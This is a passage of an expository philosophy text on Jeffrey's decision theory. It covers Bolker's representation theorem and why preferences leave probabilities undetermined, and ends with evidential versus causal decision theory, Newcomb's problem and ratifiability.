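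Bolker asked decision theorists to find interesting rankings of this three-dimensional kind and axioms that characterize them. He also asked what the jeffrey function means in general, since averaging and continuity guarantee that one exists even without impartiality. He had first studied averaging hoping to prove theorems about quantum mechanics, where propositions don't form a Boolean algebra, and says he never came close.

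### Why the algebra has to be atomless

The cautious agent also shows why the theorem needs atomlessness. Suppose the four colours are the only possibilities and she can't divide them any further. Her ranking then satisfies impartiality, because the axiom applies only if blue and red are ranked equally when each is joined to some third proposition. They never are, whether the third proposition is green, brown or "green or brown", which gives £80 with blue and £76 with red. Her ranking is also complete and transitive, and it satisfies averaging. It satisfies continuity because a growing or shrinking sequence of propositions must eventually stop changing when there are only finitely many of them. So on a finite algebra, a ranking can satisfy every axiom except atomlessness and still not come from any probabilities.

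Now let her divide blue by tossing coins, and suppose her new ranking is still complete and transitive and satisfies averaging and continuity. We can then catch her in four steps:

1. She prefers "red or green" to "blue or green". Keep a part of blue and discard the rest. The smaller the part, the better "this part of blue, or green" becomes, so for some part it ranks level with "red or green".

2. That part of blue pays nothing, like red. By impartiality, "this part of blue, or brown" must rank level with "red or brown".

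3. Adding the rest of blue, which also pays nothing, makes "this part of blue, or brown" worse, by averaging. So "blue or brown" must rank below "red or brown".

4. But she ranks it above, so she violates impartiality.

Atomlessness therefore ensures there are enough exact ties for impartiality to apply to. The Stanford Encyclopedia justifies atomlessness with the argument that we can divide any way a proposition might be true according to how a coin would land. It is still strange to require a student deciding whether to study to have preferences about endless series of coin tosses.

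In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce argues that this strangeness is harmless. An agent who fits Jeffrey's formula can violate only two axioms of his extended version of Bolker's theorem, completeness and non-atomicity. He interprets these two axioms as requiring only that her ranking can be extended to a complete ranking of an atomless algebra without violating the other axioms.

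The student passes this test. If we add a fair coin that she doesn't care about, "study and pass and get heads" has half the probability of "study and pass" and the same desirability, and we can do the same for every other proposition and every further toss. The cautious agent fails. If she could extend her ranking to an atomless algebra without violating an axiom, Bolker's theorem would guarantee that some probabilities fit it, but none do. Joyce's reading therefore keeps the assumption useful without making it psychologically implausible. It doesn't answer the doubt about impartiality, since the extended ranking must still satisfy that axiom.

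### Conditions for a finite algebra

An alternative is to find axioms strong enough for a finite algebra, so that there is no need for imaginary coins. The student has fifteen possible propositions and therefore 105 pairs to compare. We want eight numbers, a value of P and a value of M for each of her four worlds, such that

M(A) × P(B) > M(B) × P(A)

whenever A ranks above B, with the two sides equal whenever they rank level. The question is when such a system has a solution.

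Domotor's *Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities* (1978) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a representation to exist. Bolker's axioms are sufficient, but they require an atomless algebra, which isn't necessary. Domotor uses a separation argument, which shows that a system of inequalities has a solution by finding a plane with everything that should be positive on one side. The logician Dana Scott had used this method in 1964 for finite measurement problems, where the inequalities are linear. Jeffrey's inequalities are harder because they multiply the unknowns together.

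Domotor's representation uses a finitely additive probability and takes its numbers from an extension of the real numbers that includes infinitesimals. Conditions that guarantee a solution to a large system of inequalities tend to be hard to recognize as principles of rational preference, because they usually have to constrain long lists of comparisons at once. Averaging involves only three propositions at a time, and most people can see the point of it.

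### Incomplete preferences and imprecise probabilities

Konek observes that Jeffrey counts an agent as indifferent between A and B whenever she prefers neither. This makes completeness automatic, but it doesn't distinguish indifference from being unable to compare the options. Suppose the student can't decide between studying and going out, and someone offers her a small reward for studying. If she was indifferent, she should now prefer studying, but if she couldn't compare the two, she may still be undecided.

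An agent who can't compare every two propositions can be described by a set of pairs of probability and desirability functions instead of a single pair. According to Konek, Bradley proved a representation theorem of this kind for Jeffrey's theory, in which the agent prefers A to B exactly when every pair in the set ranks A above B.

Suppose the student thinks her chance of passing without studying is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5, and that studying would add exactly 0.3 to it. Not studying is then worth between 3 and 5, and studying is worth between 4 and 6. The ranges overlap, but studying is better by 1 in every pair, so she prefers it. If she instead thought studying could add anything from 0.1 to 0.3, it would be better by 1 in some pairs and worse by 1 in others. She would then have no preference, even with an added reward of 0.5 for studying.

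In other cases we can compare the ranges alone. In an example of Konek's, a driver can pay 10 for protection or refuse, and loses 400 if her windshield is smashed. She has no exact probabilities, but she is more than 90% sure that it will stay intact if she pays and more than 90% sure that it will be smashed if she refuses. At worst, paying is worth 0.1 × (−410) + 0.9 × (−10) = −50. At best, refusing is worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−400) = −360. So she should pay, even without exact probabilities. By the state-by-state formula, though, she should refuse, because refusing saves her 10 whether or not the windshield is smashed.

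Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) did earlier work of this kind on gambles. In *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, they modify the axioms of Ramsey, Savage and others so that the agent doesn't have to compare every pair of options, and they represent her preferences with a set of expected utilities. To turn this into a set of probability-utility pairs, they need two more axioms about how far the value of an outcome may depend on the state in which it occurs. Jeffrey's theory doesn't require an outcome to have the same value in every state, but it also has no gambles with which to test the agent's preferences.

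The versions based on Jeffrey's theory have a problem with their axioms. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley bases imprecise belief on the idea that rational preferences are those we could coherently complete. Konek points out that Bradley's axioms therefore assume that the agent's preferences have a minimal extension that satisfies Jeffrey's axioms and keeps all her strict preferences. But a large part of what we want from the axioms is to settle whether an incomplete ranking has such an extension. Konek lists finding satisfactory axioms for incomplete preferences among propositions as an open problem.

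## Why preferences leave probabilities undetermined

The pairs of probability and desirability functions that fit the student's ranking can disagree about which of two results she thinks more likely.

### Bolker's uniqueness theorem

Suppose that P and des represent someone's preferences, with the tautology at zero. Let c be any number that keeps 1 + c × des(X) positive for every proposition X in her ranking. Bolker proved that the following pair represents the same preferences:

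P_c(X) = P(X) × (1 + c × des(X))

des_c(X) = des(X) × (1 + c) / (1 + c × des(X))

The factor 1 + c in the second equation only keeps the unit fixed, so that a proposition worth 1 is still worth 1. Broome's version of the theorem also includes the converse, that any pair representing her preferences comes from the first pair by a transformation of this kind, apart from changes of zero and unit.

For the student, c can be anything between about −0.18 and 0.15. Below −0.18, "not study and pass" would have a negative probability, and above 0.15, "study and fail" would. The table lists the propositions from best to worst and compares her original numbers, on Jeffrey's scale, with those for c = 0.1 and c = −0.1.

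| | P | des | P, c = 0.1 | des, c = 0.1 | P, c = −0.1 | des, c = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not study and pass | 0.15 | 5.5 | 0.2325 | 3.90 | 0.0675 | 11 |
| pass | 0.55 | 4.05 | 0.7725 | 3.17 | 0.3275 | 6.11 |
| study and pass | 0.40 | 3.5 | 0.54 | 2.85 | 0.26 | 4.85 |
| study | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.575 | 1.43 | 0.425 | 1.59 |
| not study | 0.50 | −1.5 | 0.425 | −1.94 | 0.575 | −1.17 |
| not study and fail | 0.35 | −4.5 | 0.1925 | −9 | 0.5075 | −2.79 |
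| fail | 0.45 | −4.94 | 0.2275 | −10.76 | 0.6725 | −2.98 |
| study and fail | 0.10 | −6.5 | 0.035 | −20.43 | 0.165 | −3.55 |

All three pairs put the propositions in the same order, so her preferences don't determine which pair describes her. With c = 0.1 she is fairly confident of passing and dreads failing, while with c = −0.1 she expects to fail and doesn't mind very much. On her original numbers, "study and pass" is less probable than "fail" (0.40 against 0.45), but with c = 0.1 it is more than twice as probable (0.54 against 0.2275).

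We can see in three steps why the new numbers still obey Jeffrey's theory. As before, M(X) is P(X) × des(X).

1. The first equation says that P_c(X) = P(X) + c × M(X). Both terms are additive, so P_c is too, and since M(T) = 0, the total probability is still 1.

2. The product P_c(X) × des_c(X) equals (1 + c) × M(X), which is also additive. That is the desirability axiom in its product form.

3. If two propositions had desirabilities x and y, the difference between their new desirabilities is (1 + c)(x − y) / [(1 + cx)(1 + cy)]. This has the same sign as x − y, so the order stays the same.

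The student's preferences would not determine her numbers even if she had many more propositions to rank. Suppose she tosses a coin again and again to make her algebra atomless. Each toss splits "study and pass" into two halves with the same desirability, so the transformation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The same holds within every other world. The coin tosses rule out many other representations, but not the ones this transformation produces.

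In the example of the three holidays, the zero and unit of utility were conventions, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities carried information about the traveller. In Jeffrey's theory, even these relative sizes can change while the preferences stay the same. On the student's original numbers, the gap between studying and not studying is a third of the gap between passing and failing, but with c = 0.1 it is about a quarter. Studying originally lowered her utility by 2 whether she passed or failed. With c = 0.1, it lowers her utility by about 1 if she passes and 11 if she fails.

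### What her preferences do settle

A proposition that ranks level with the tautology has desirability zero, so its probability is the same for every value of c. For example, the probability of the student's "heads" stays at one half. If two propositions rank level with each other, the ratio of their probabilities also stays the same.

The student's preferences also settle some probability comparisons between propositions at different levels of her ranking. For every permitted c, she is more confident that she will fail without studying than that she will study and fail. We can see this from her ranking by joining each of these propositions to "not study and pass", which is worth 5.5. The result is worth 0.7 with "study and fail" and −1.5 with "not study and fail". "Study and fail" is the worse of the two, yet it lowers the value less, so she must think it less probable.

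Joyce calls the comparisons that hold in every representation the agent's "manifest confidence ranking". This ranking is incomplete, because her preferences don't settle whether she is more confident of passing than of studying. They are compatible with any probability of passing between about 0.15 and 0.89.

### Why unbounded desirabilities would help

Because 1 + c × des(X) must stay positive, c is limited to a range that narrows as desirabilities become more extreme. If desirabilities have no upper bound, c cannot be negative, because a good enough proposition would make the expression negative. If they have no lower bound, c cannot be positive. If they have neither bound, c must be zero, and the agent's preferences determine a single probability function.

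Desirabilities that are unbounded in only one direction aren't enough to determine the probabilities. Suppose desirabilities range from −1 up to 10 without reaching 10. With c = −0.1, a proposition worth 9 becomes worth 81, one worth 9.9 becomes worth 891, and one worth 9.99 becomes worth 8,991. The same preferences therefore have one representation with an upper limit and another without. Broome remarks that being unbounded in this sense needn't mean that anything is extremely desirable.

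Many decision theorists reject desirabilities that are unbounded in both directions, usually because of the St Petersburg paradox. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and gives you a prize worth 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the game's expected utility, which is therefore infinite. If utilities have no upper limit, we can always find prizes for such a game. Joyce thinks these cases give agents a compelling reason not to have unbounded preferences, so he expects Jeffrey's probabilities to be undetermined as a rule.

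Broome replies that the paradox requires us to give each prize a probability of our choosing, which Jeffrey's theory doesn't let us do. The better propositions may be so improbable that the expected value stays finite. This saves the theory from having to include the game, but it makes the agent's good sense depend on what she happens to believe. If an experience led her, by the rule for learning without certainty, to shift her probabilities for those propositions to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, her expectations would become infinite.

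It is also hard to say what unbounded preferences would be like. An agent with them can't regard any proposition as the best or the worst, but many bounded rankings have no best or worst proposition either. Jeffrey gives an exact condition for a ranking to be unbounded, but Broome finds it "intuitively opaque".

### How Savage obtains a single probability function

Savage could use bets to find out whether the student is more confident of "study and pass" than of "fail", but Jeffrey's theory doesn't use bets. Broome reports that Bolker and Jeffrey themselves attribute this difference to the richer set of preferences in other theories, which includes preferences among gambles that nothing in the world could bring about.

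Joyce regards the uniqueness that Savage and others obtain this way as "mostly smoke and mirrors". To compare the probabilities of any two events X and Y, their theories need a pair of prospects A and B. A's outcome if X happens must be exactly as desirable as B's outcome if Y happens, and A's outcome if X doesn't happen must be exactly as desirable as B's if Y doesn't. Savage guarantees this with constant acts. For the student, a large enough sum of money might make failing exactly as good as studying and passing. But when X and Y are at opposite ends of someone's ranking, Joyce thinks there will often be no remotely plausible prospects that match, and a theory needs them in every case to yield unique probabilities.

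Even with all these acts, Savage's probabilities are unique only if the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* shows that if it can depend on the state, almost any probabilities will fit the same preferences. In the umbrella example, rain had a probability of 0.30. If we change it to 0.60, halve all the utilities in the rain column, and multiply those in the dry column by 1.75, taking the umbrella is still worth 0.60 × 0 + 0.40 × (−1.75) = −0.7, and leaving it is still worth 0.60 × (−5) + 0.40 × 0 = −3. Every other act also keeps its value.

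These points weaken the case for preferring Savage's theory because it delivers unique probabilities. They don't show that an agent's probabilities really are undetermined.

### Adding judgments of confidence

Joyce's own solution is to have the agent rank propositions by how confident she is of them, as well as by desirability, and to give the confidence ranking its own axioms. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti supplied four. She can compare any two propositions by confidence, her comparisons are transitive, she is more confident of a tautology than of a contradiction, and if two propositions are each incompatible with a third, joining the third to both with "or" doesn't change which she is more confident of.

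The conditions so far on an agent's confidence ranking don't guarantee that any numerical probabilities fit it. The mathematician Villegas showed in 1964 that exactly one probability function fits the ranking if we add two more conditions. The first is that every proposition she doesn't rule out is entailed by a less likely one that she doesn't rule out either. The second concerns sequences of propositions in which each entails the next. If no proposition in such a sequence is more likely than Y, then their disjunction isn't more likely than Y either.

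The two rankings must also agree, and Joyce's main condition for this is the one we just applied to the two ways of failing. Suppose X is at least as good as Y, but joining X to a third proposition gives a worse result than joining Y to it. She must then be more confident of X than of Y if the third proposition is better than both, and less confident of X if it is worse than both. Given this condition and one about propositions with zero probability, Joyce proves that a single probability function and a desirability function fit both rankings.

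A single judgment is enough to determine c. Suppose the student considers passing exactly as likely as an event made up of coin tosses. Coin-toss probabilities don't depend on c, so we can use them as a measuring rod. If the event has a probability of 0.7725, then

c = (0.7725 − 0.55) / (0.55 × 4.05) = 0.1

and if it has a probability of 0.55, c is zero.

As a result, we can no longer derive the laws of probability from rational preference, as Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage hoped to do. Joyce shows why Jeffrey's theory couldn't have done this anyway. Suppose that the student is more confident of passing than of studying, and also more confident of failing than of not studying. No probabilities allow this, since the probabilities of passing and failing must add up to 1, and so must those of studying and not studying. But her preferences don't settle either comparison, so they can satisfy every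 axiom while she holds both opinions. Joyce concludes that we must impose the laws of probability on her beliefs directly.

### Adding conditionals

Bradley keeps the idea that preferences determine beliefs but gives the agent more preferences, since she also ranks conditionals such as "if the coin lands heads, she studies and passes, and if it lands tails, she studies and fails".

On the student's original numbers, Bradley's formula for conditionals makes this prospect worth 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × (−6.5) = −1.5, the same as not studying. With c = 0.1 it is worth about −8.8, much worse than not studying, which is worth −1.94. With c = −0.1 it is worth 0.65, better than not studying, which is worth −1.17. So if she can tell us how she ranks this one prospect, we know a lot more about c.

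The ordinary proposition that she studies and either passes with heads or fails with tails doesn't help. It is worth 1.5, the same as studying, because she is four times as likely to pass as to fail if she studies. With conditionals, the chances of heads and tails replace her chances of passing and failing.

Bradley uses this to build a scale without numbers. He first looks for a proposition, such as a coin landing heads, that is as likely as its negation and makes no difference to how much the agent wants the prospects in question. He then defines the sum of two prospects X and Y as the prospect Z for which she is indifferent between getting Z on heads and the neutral tautology on tails, and getting X on heads and Y on tails. This addition behaves like adding lengths, so a standard theorem on measurement gives desirabilities that are unique apart from the unit. His other conditions then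 give unique probabilities.

This method has the advantage of avoiding Bolker's impartiality axiom, but it depends on preferences between conditional prospects, and the student may not have any. She knows what it would be like to hear that she will pass. It is harder to say how welcome it would be to hear that she will pass if a coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails, when she is sure that the coin has nothing to do with her exam. Bradley does not read the prospect as a causal gamble, but Joyce classes his 1999 version of the theory with Savage's because it assumes that any prospect can be made exactly as good as any other by adding something to it.

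### Accepting the indeterminacy

Jeffrey doesn't think a rational person needs a definite probability for everything. He compares probabilistic judgment to ordinary judgment, in which we accept some propositions as true and leave others open. In his view, being consistent means having preferences that at least one combination of probabilities and utilities represents, even if several do.

The indeterminacy can't affect the decisions of someone who chooses the option with the highest desirability, because all the representations rank her options the same way. But it can matter to a causal decision theorist. Suppose the student has to choose between a bold essay topic and a safe one, and the examiner is either generous or strict. She thinks the four combinations are equally likely, and her choice has no influence on the examiner.

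| | generous | strict |
|---|---|---|
| bold | 5 | −5 |
| safe | 1 | −1 |

Jeffrey's formula gives both topics a value of zero, and they remain tied for every permitted value of c. Lewis's formula, which uses the same probability of a generous examiner for both topics, also gives both a value of zero on these numbers. But with c = 0.1 it gives −1.47 to the bold topic and 0.22 to the safe one, and with c = −0.1 it gives 1.2 to the bold topic and −0.18 to the safe one. Preferences among propositions therefore don't always determine what causal decision theory recommends. Anyone who wants to use Jeffrey's framework for beliefs and desires and a causal rule for choosing needs one of the other two solutions, or must accept that some choices have no determinate answer.

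### Are beliefs anything over and above preferences?

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* distinguishes constructivists, who regard probabilities as a way of describing patterns in a person's preferences, from realists, who think that degrees of belief are psychologically real and help to cause preferences.

A constructivist who accepts Jeffrey's theory must say there is no fact about whether the student is more confident of "study and pass" than of "fail". This is a problem because she may have a firm opinion on the matter. Joyce adds that on this view, a person with mild preferences could not form some opinions that a person with stronger preferences could. If the student cared without limit about success and failure, c would have to be zero and all her comparisons would be settled. But how strongly she feels has nothing to do with her ability to judge what is likely. Joyce's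 example is a Buddhist without desires, who resembles Eriksson and Hájek's person who is indifferent between all outcomes.

Even theories that deliver a single probability function face a further problem. Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), points out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability, unless we assume expected utility theory from the start. In his example, degrees of belief run from 1 to 10, and each is 9 times the probability plus 1. For the umbrella, rain has a degree of belief of 3.7 and dry weather 7.3. Suppose the agent multiplies each utility by its degree of belief, subtracts the utility once, and adds up the results. Taking the umbrella then scores −6.3 and leaving it scores −27. These are 9 times the usual expected utilities, so she makes the same choices.

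*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* takes the view that Zynda has only changed the scale, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and that the two descriptions represent the same state of mind. That seems right to me for Zynda's example, since anyone who knows one set of numbers can work out the other without knowing anything else about her. But to convert probabilities using Bolker's transformations, we also need to know how desirable each proposition is, and the conversion can change which of two propositions is more probable. A realist should therefore say that at most one of the student's columns of probabilities is correct, even though her preferences can't show which.

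Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue more generally against using these theorems to say what degrees of belief and utilities are, or to show that rational people's beliefs must obey the laws of probability. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that the theorems don't show that the probabilities constructed from someone's preferences are her degrees of belief. Bolker's result makes this gap easy to see in Jeffrey's theory, because we can construct many probability functions from the same preferences, and they can't all be her degrees of belief.

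### Adding up people's utilities

In Jeffrey's theory, preferences can leave probabilities undetermined, which also affects an argument in ethics. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if individual and social preferences all obey expected utility theory, and also meet a modest condition named after Vilfredo Pareto, then society's utility is the sum of individual utilities. The condition is that society is indifferent between two options when everyone is, and prefers A to B when someone does and nobody prefers B to A. Harsanyi took the theorem to support utilitarianism.

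Broome tested Harsanyi's theorem in Jeffrey's framework. He expected it to be easier to prove there, because each person has more utility functions available and some of them should add up to society's. He found it harder. In other frameworks, when people have their own subjective probabilities, proofs of the theorem first show that Pareto's condition forces everyone to agree on them. In Jeffrey's framework, individuals and society need to agree only on the probabilities of propositions that everybody ranks equally with the tautology.

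One of Broome's counterexamples can be told as a story in which two people, here called Ann and Bob, may each win a prize. Each values winning at 1 and not winning at −1, and both think the four possible results are equally likely.

| | Ann | Bob | society's desirability | society's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither wins | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1/4 |
| only Bob wins | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |
| both win | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
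| only Ann wins | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3/8 |

If a proposition is worth a to Ann and b to Bob, it is worth 2(a + b) / (4 + a − b) to society. This rises whenever a or b does, so Pareto's condition holds. But "Ann doesn't win" is worth −1 to Ann, 0 to Bob and −2/3 to society, while "Bob doesn't win" is worth 0 to Ann, −1 to Bob and −2/5 to society. Broome shows that no permitted change to the three utility functions makes society's the sum of Ann's and Bob's.

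To exclude such cases, he adds two assumptions, neither of which is enough alone. The first is that everyone's preferences are unbounded in both directions, which removes the freedom in Bolker's theorem. The second is that, for each person and each proposition, there is another proposition that this person ranks equal to it and everyone else ranks equal to the tautology. For example, nuclear war is near the bottom of most people's rankings, so there would have to be something that is as bad as nuclear war for Ann but that everyone else is indifferent to. Broome calls the second assumption implausible, and thinks it would be a large coincidence if everyone's preferences were unbounded.

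He suspects that other versions of the theorem work only because they require society's preferences to satisfy Pareto's condition over causally impossible gambles. He has more faith in a version about what is good for people rather than what they prefer. He argues that judgments of what is good under uncertainty have to use the same probabilities for everyone, so the difficulty about agreement doesn't arise. The theorem then needs only that, for each person, some proposition matters to them and is neutral for everyone else.

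## Choosing the act that would be the best news

Jeffrey's 1965 book *The Logic of Decision* claims that desirability measures how much a rational agent wants a proposition to be true, and that she should choose the option with the highest desirability. One can accept the first claim and reject the second, as Joyce does. He thinks every reasonable decision theory, including his own causal one, has to incorporate the book's account of belief and desire.

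### The evidential rule

The claim about choice is the evidential decision rule, under which an agent takes the option she would be happiest to learn she had taken. To compare her options, she considers what else would probably be true given that she took each one. The student therefore studies, because studying is a sign that she will pass.

The rule doesn't depend on what studying causes. Jeffrey recalls in *Probability Kinematics and Causality* that he meant the absence of causal ideas from *The Logic of Decision* to be a virtue. Philosophers have long found causation hard to analyze, and the student can follow the rule using only her conditional probabilities.

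### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, separates what an act is a sign of from what it brings about. You can take a closed box alone or add an open one containing $1,000, and the closed box holds $1,000,000 only if a predictor expected you to leave the open one. Suppose now that he is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and that utility is proportional to money. Then

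des(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

des(two boxes) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

By the evidential rule, you should take one box.

Causal decision theorists use the same probability p that the closed box is full for both options, because you can't change its contents now. Taking only the closed box is then worth p × 1,000,000, and taking both is worth 1,000 more, whatever p is.

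The two rules can disagree even when the predictor is barely better than chance. Jeffrey points out that taking one box is better news whenever it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001. If the predictor were right only 50.1% of the time, the expected payoff would be 501,000 given one box and 500,000 given two.

### What each side uses the news for

Evidential decision theorists say that the news value of an act is how well you should expect to do if you perform it. An honest forecast of your winnings would be $990,000 if you take one box and $11,000 if you take two. They see no reason to ignore this forecast when choosing. They can also point out that people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, unlike people who take two.

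Causal decision theorists accept the forecast but deny that it measures what you can achieve by choosing. On their view, the news value of your act is useful for predicting how you will do and for judging how pleased or worried to be once you have chosen. In the story where studying doesn't help but conscientious students pass more often, the student's parents would be right to be glad to hear that she is studying, even though she would gain nothing by it. Lewis called the evidential rule "an irrational policy of managing the news". Causal decision theorists say that the people who leave with a million had a full box in front of them before they chose, and that each of them could have had $1,000 more.

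Causal decision theorists can add that a friend who saw inside the closed box would want you to take both boxes, whatever the friend saw. This argument isn't enough on its own, because someone who already knew the student's exam result would also prefer her not to have studied, whether she passed or failed, and yet in the ordinary exam she should study. Causal decision theorists reply that her result depends on whether she studies, whereas the contents of the box don't depend on what you take. Evidential decision theorists reply that in both cases the choice is evidence about what the observer knows. The two sides disagree about when a dominance argument is legitimate, so this argument can't settle which side is right.

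### Joyce's general formula

Joyce argues that both theories apply one formula to different kinds of supposition. Let P(X ‖ C) be the probability of X on the supposition that C is true. He requires the probabilities under any supposition to obey the laws of probability and to give C itself a probability of 1. P(X ‖ C) must also be at least as high as the ordinary probability of "C and X". The desirability of X on the supposition that C is then

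des(X ‖ C) = Σ [P(w and X ‖ C) / P(X ‖ C)] × u(w)

where w ranges over the possible worlds. This is Jeffrey's formula with P(… ‖ C) in place of the agent's ordinary probabilities. Joyce's rule is to choose A only if des(A ‖ A) is at least as high as des(B ‖ B) for every alternative B, so the agent evaluates each option on the supposition that she takes it.

One way to suppose something is to condition on it, as Jeffrey's formula does. Another is imaging, which David Lewis introduced. Imaging moves the probability of each world where the supposition is false to the most similar world where it is true. In Newcomb's problem, assume that you are initially as likely to take one box as two. Assume also that if you take both boxes and the closed box is full, it is also full in the most similar world where you take only that box.

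| World | Utility | Probability | Conditioning on one box | Imaging on one box | Conditioning on two boxes | Imaging on two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one box, full | 1,000,000 | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| one box, empty | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| two boxes, full | 1,001,000 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| two boxes, empty | 1,000 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| **Expected utility** | | | 990,000 | 500,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

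Conditioning therefore gives the evidential figures, and imaging gives the causal ones, with p equal to 0.5. They differ because conditioning keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining worlds. Among the worlds where you take one box, a full box was 99 times as probable as an empty one, and it still is after conditioning. Imaging moves the probability of the worlds where you take two boxes, in which the box is usually empty, to worlds where you take one, and the ratio falls to 1. Joyce notes that conditioning is the only kind of supposition that always keeps these ratios.

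In the ordinary exam, the two kinds of supposition agree. Suppose again that there is a 0.3 probability that the student would pass either way and a 0.5 probability that she would pass only if she studied, and that her choice is no evidence about which is true. Conditioning on studying gives a probability of 0.8 for passing. Imaging gives 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, because it moves the probability of each world where she doesn't study but would have passed if she had to a world where she studies and passes. If her result depends only on her conscientiousness, conditioning still gives 0.8, but imaging gives 0.55.

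### Is all value news value?

The general formula is the basis for Joyce's view that all value is news value from some point of view. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* supports this view by extending Bolker's theorem to beliefs and preferences under suppositions. We get evidential decision theory by adding a condition that makes supposing the same as conditioning, and causal decision theory by adding whatever conditions we think causal beliefs should obey. Evidential decision theorists therefore can't claim Bolker's theorem as an advantage of their theory.

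It is less clear that causal value is a kind of *news* value. Imaging gives taking one box a value of 500,000, but no news about your choice would be worth that. If you learned that you had taken one box, you would expect $990,000. And once you suppose that you have taken one box, it is certain that you have, and news of what is already certain is worth nothing on Jeffrey's scale. So the figure measures how well things would go overall if you took one box. The same chapter similarly describes the goal of action as producing the best state of affairs after the act.

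Stated without the word "news", Joyce's conclusion is that an option's value is a probability-weighted average of the utilities of worlds, computed on the supposition that the agent chooses it. This leaves open which kind of supposition to use. Joyce thinks the agent's causal beliefs should determine it, and that we can't analyze those beliefs in terms of conditional probabilities alone, though he says he doesn't argue for this view in the paper. Jeffrey spent much of his later career looking for such an analysis.

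### Jeffrey's repair

Jeffrey turned against his original rule because of Newcomb's problem, but he still hoped to avoid causal notions, so in 1983 he added a requirement he called ratifiability. An option is ratifiable if it is still the best one assuming your final decision is to take it.

Skyrms gives a precise version. Let the columns K be states that the agent can't influence. The value of B on the supposition that she chooses A is

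U(B given A) = Σ P(K given A) × des(B and K)

and A is ratifiable if no alternative B has a higher value than A does on that supposition. In Newcomb's problem:

| | value of one box | value of two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| supposing you choose one box | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| supposing you choose two boxes | 10,000 | 11,000 |

If you had decided to take only the closed box, you would expect it to be full and would want to take the other box too. Taking both boxes is therefore the only ratifiable choice.

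This version needs columns that the agent's choice doesn't influence. If we use "pass" and "fail" as the columns for the ordinary exam, a student who supposes she has decided to study has a 0.8 chance of passing. She then values studying at 6 and not studying at 0.8 × 10 = 8, so studying isn't ratifiable. Supposing she has decided not to study, she values studying at 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × (−2) = 1 and not studying at 3, so not studying is ratifiable. Ratifiability would then recommend not studying, the mistake that Jeffrey's formula avoided. With columns that describe how her result depends on studying, studying is the ratifiable option. But choosing these columns takes a causal judgment, and Skyrms points out that once we have them, we can simply maximize expected utility by the state-by-state formula.

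Jeffrey's informal definition refers to the probabilities you would have after your final decision. It fails if your act is still evidence about the prediction at that point. Skyrms mentions a case of this kind by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which Jeffrey reported in the 1983 edition. It is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the other prisoner is your clone. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do.

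We can build a similar case from Newcomb's problem. Suppose that people sometimes fail to do what they have decided, and the predictor foresees these slips too, with 99% accuracy. If you have decided to take both boxes but your hand slips and you take one, the closed box is probably full. So even after you decide to take both, taking one box has a desirability of 990,000 and taking both has 11,000. On Jeffrey's definition, only the decision to take one box is ratifiable.

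### When no option is ratifiable, or several are

Skyrms also describes a "mean demon" who punishes you for doing what he expected. You lose 50 if you choose Act 1 and he expected it, 100 if you choose Act 2 and he expected it, and nothing otherwise. You are certain that he is always right. Whichever act you suppose you have chosen, the other would have been better, so neither is ratifiable. You might toss a coin to decide, but the demon might foresee even that. Skyrms says that someone who recognizes such a problem may as well choose the act with the highest expected utility at the time, and accept that she will regret it.

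A "nice demon" rewards you for doing what he expected, with 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2, and gives you nothing if he was wrong. Both acts are then ratifiable. You are again certain that he is right, so the news that you will choose Act 2 is always better, worth 2 rather than 1. But if you are 90% sure that you will choose Act 1, you are also 90% sure that he expected it. By the causal calculation, Act 1 is then worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and Act 2 is worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

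Some philosophers hoped that evidential and causal decision theory would agree by the time an agent had made up her mind. Skyrms uses the nice demon to prove that this isn't guaranteed. He assumes that her probabilities for the states given each act change continuously as she deliberates, and that nobody can make a certain profit by betting with her. She must therefore never raise the probability of a mismatch above zero, or someone could buy a bet on a mismatch from her for nothing and sell it back at a profit. So Act 1 is worth 1 as news and Act 2 is worth 2 throughout her deliberation. If she ends up choosing Act 1, causal decision theory favors it by 1 to 0, but evidential decision theory still favors Act 2.

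An agent who knows herself well enough can escape the conflict between the causal and evidential rules in Newcomb's problem. Skyrms proves that if she knows she will end up maximizing causal expected utility, and knows how she will break ties, she must already be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, that act is taking both boxes. Taking one box then has probability zero and no defined desirability, so the evidential rule can't favor it. Because this result depends on her certainty that she is a causal decision maker, it is little help to someone who is still wondering what kind of decision maker to be.

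Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, doesn't find Jeffrey's later worries about ratifiability compelling, but he argues that valid arguments from ratifiability tacitly assume causal decision theory. Skyrms's version, for example, needs states that the agent can't influence.

### Jeffrey's view that Newcomb problems are not decisions

In the chapter on decision in his online book, Jeffrey (1999) denies that Newcomb problems are decision problems at all. He notes that he had previously accepted them as decision problems and thought that taking two boxes was correct.

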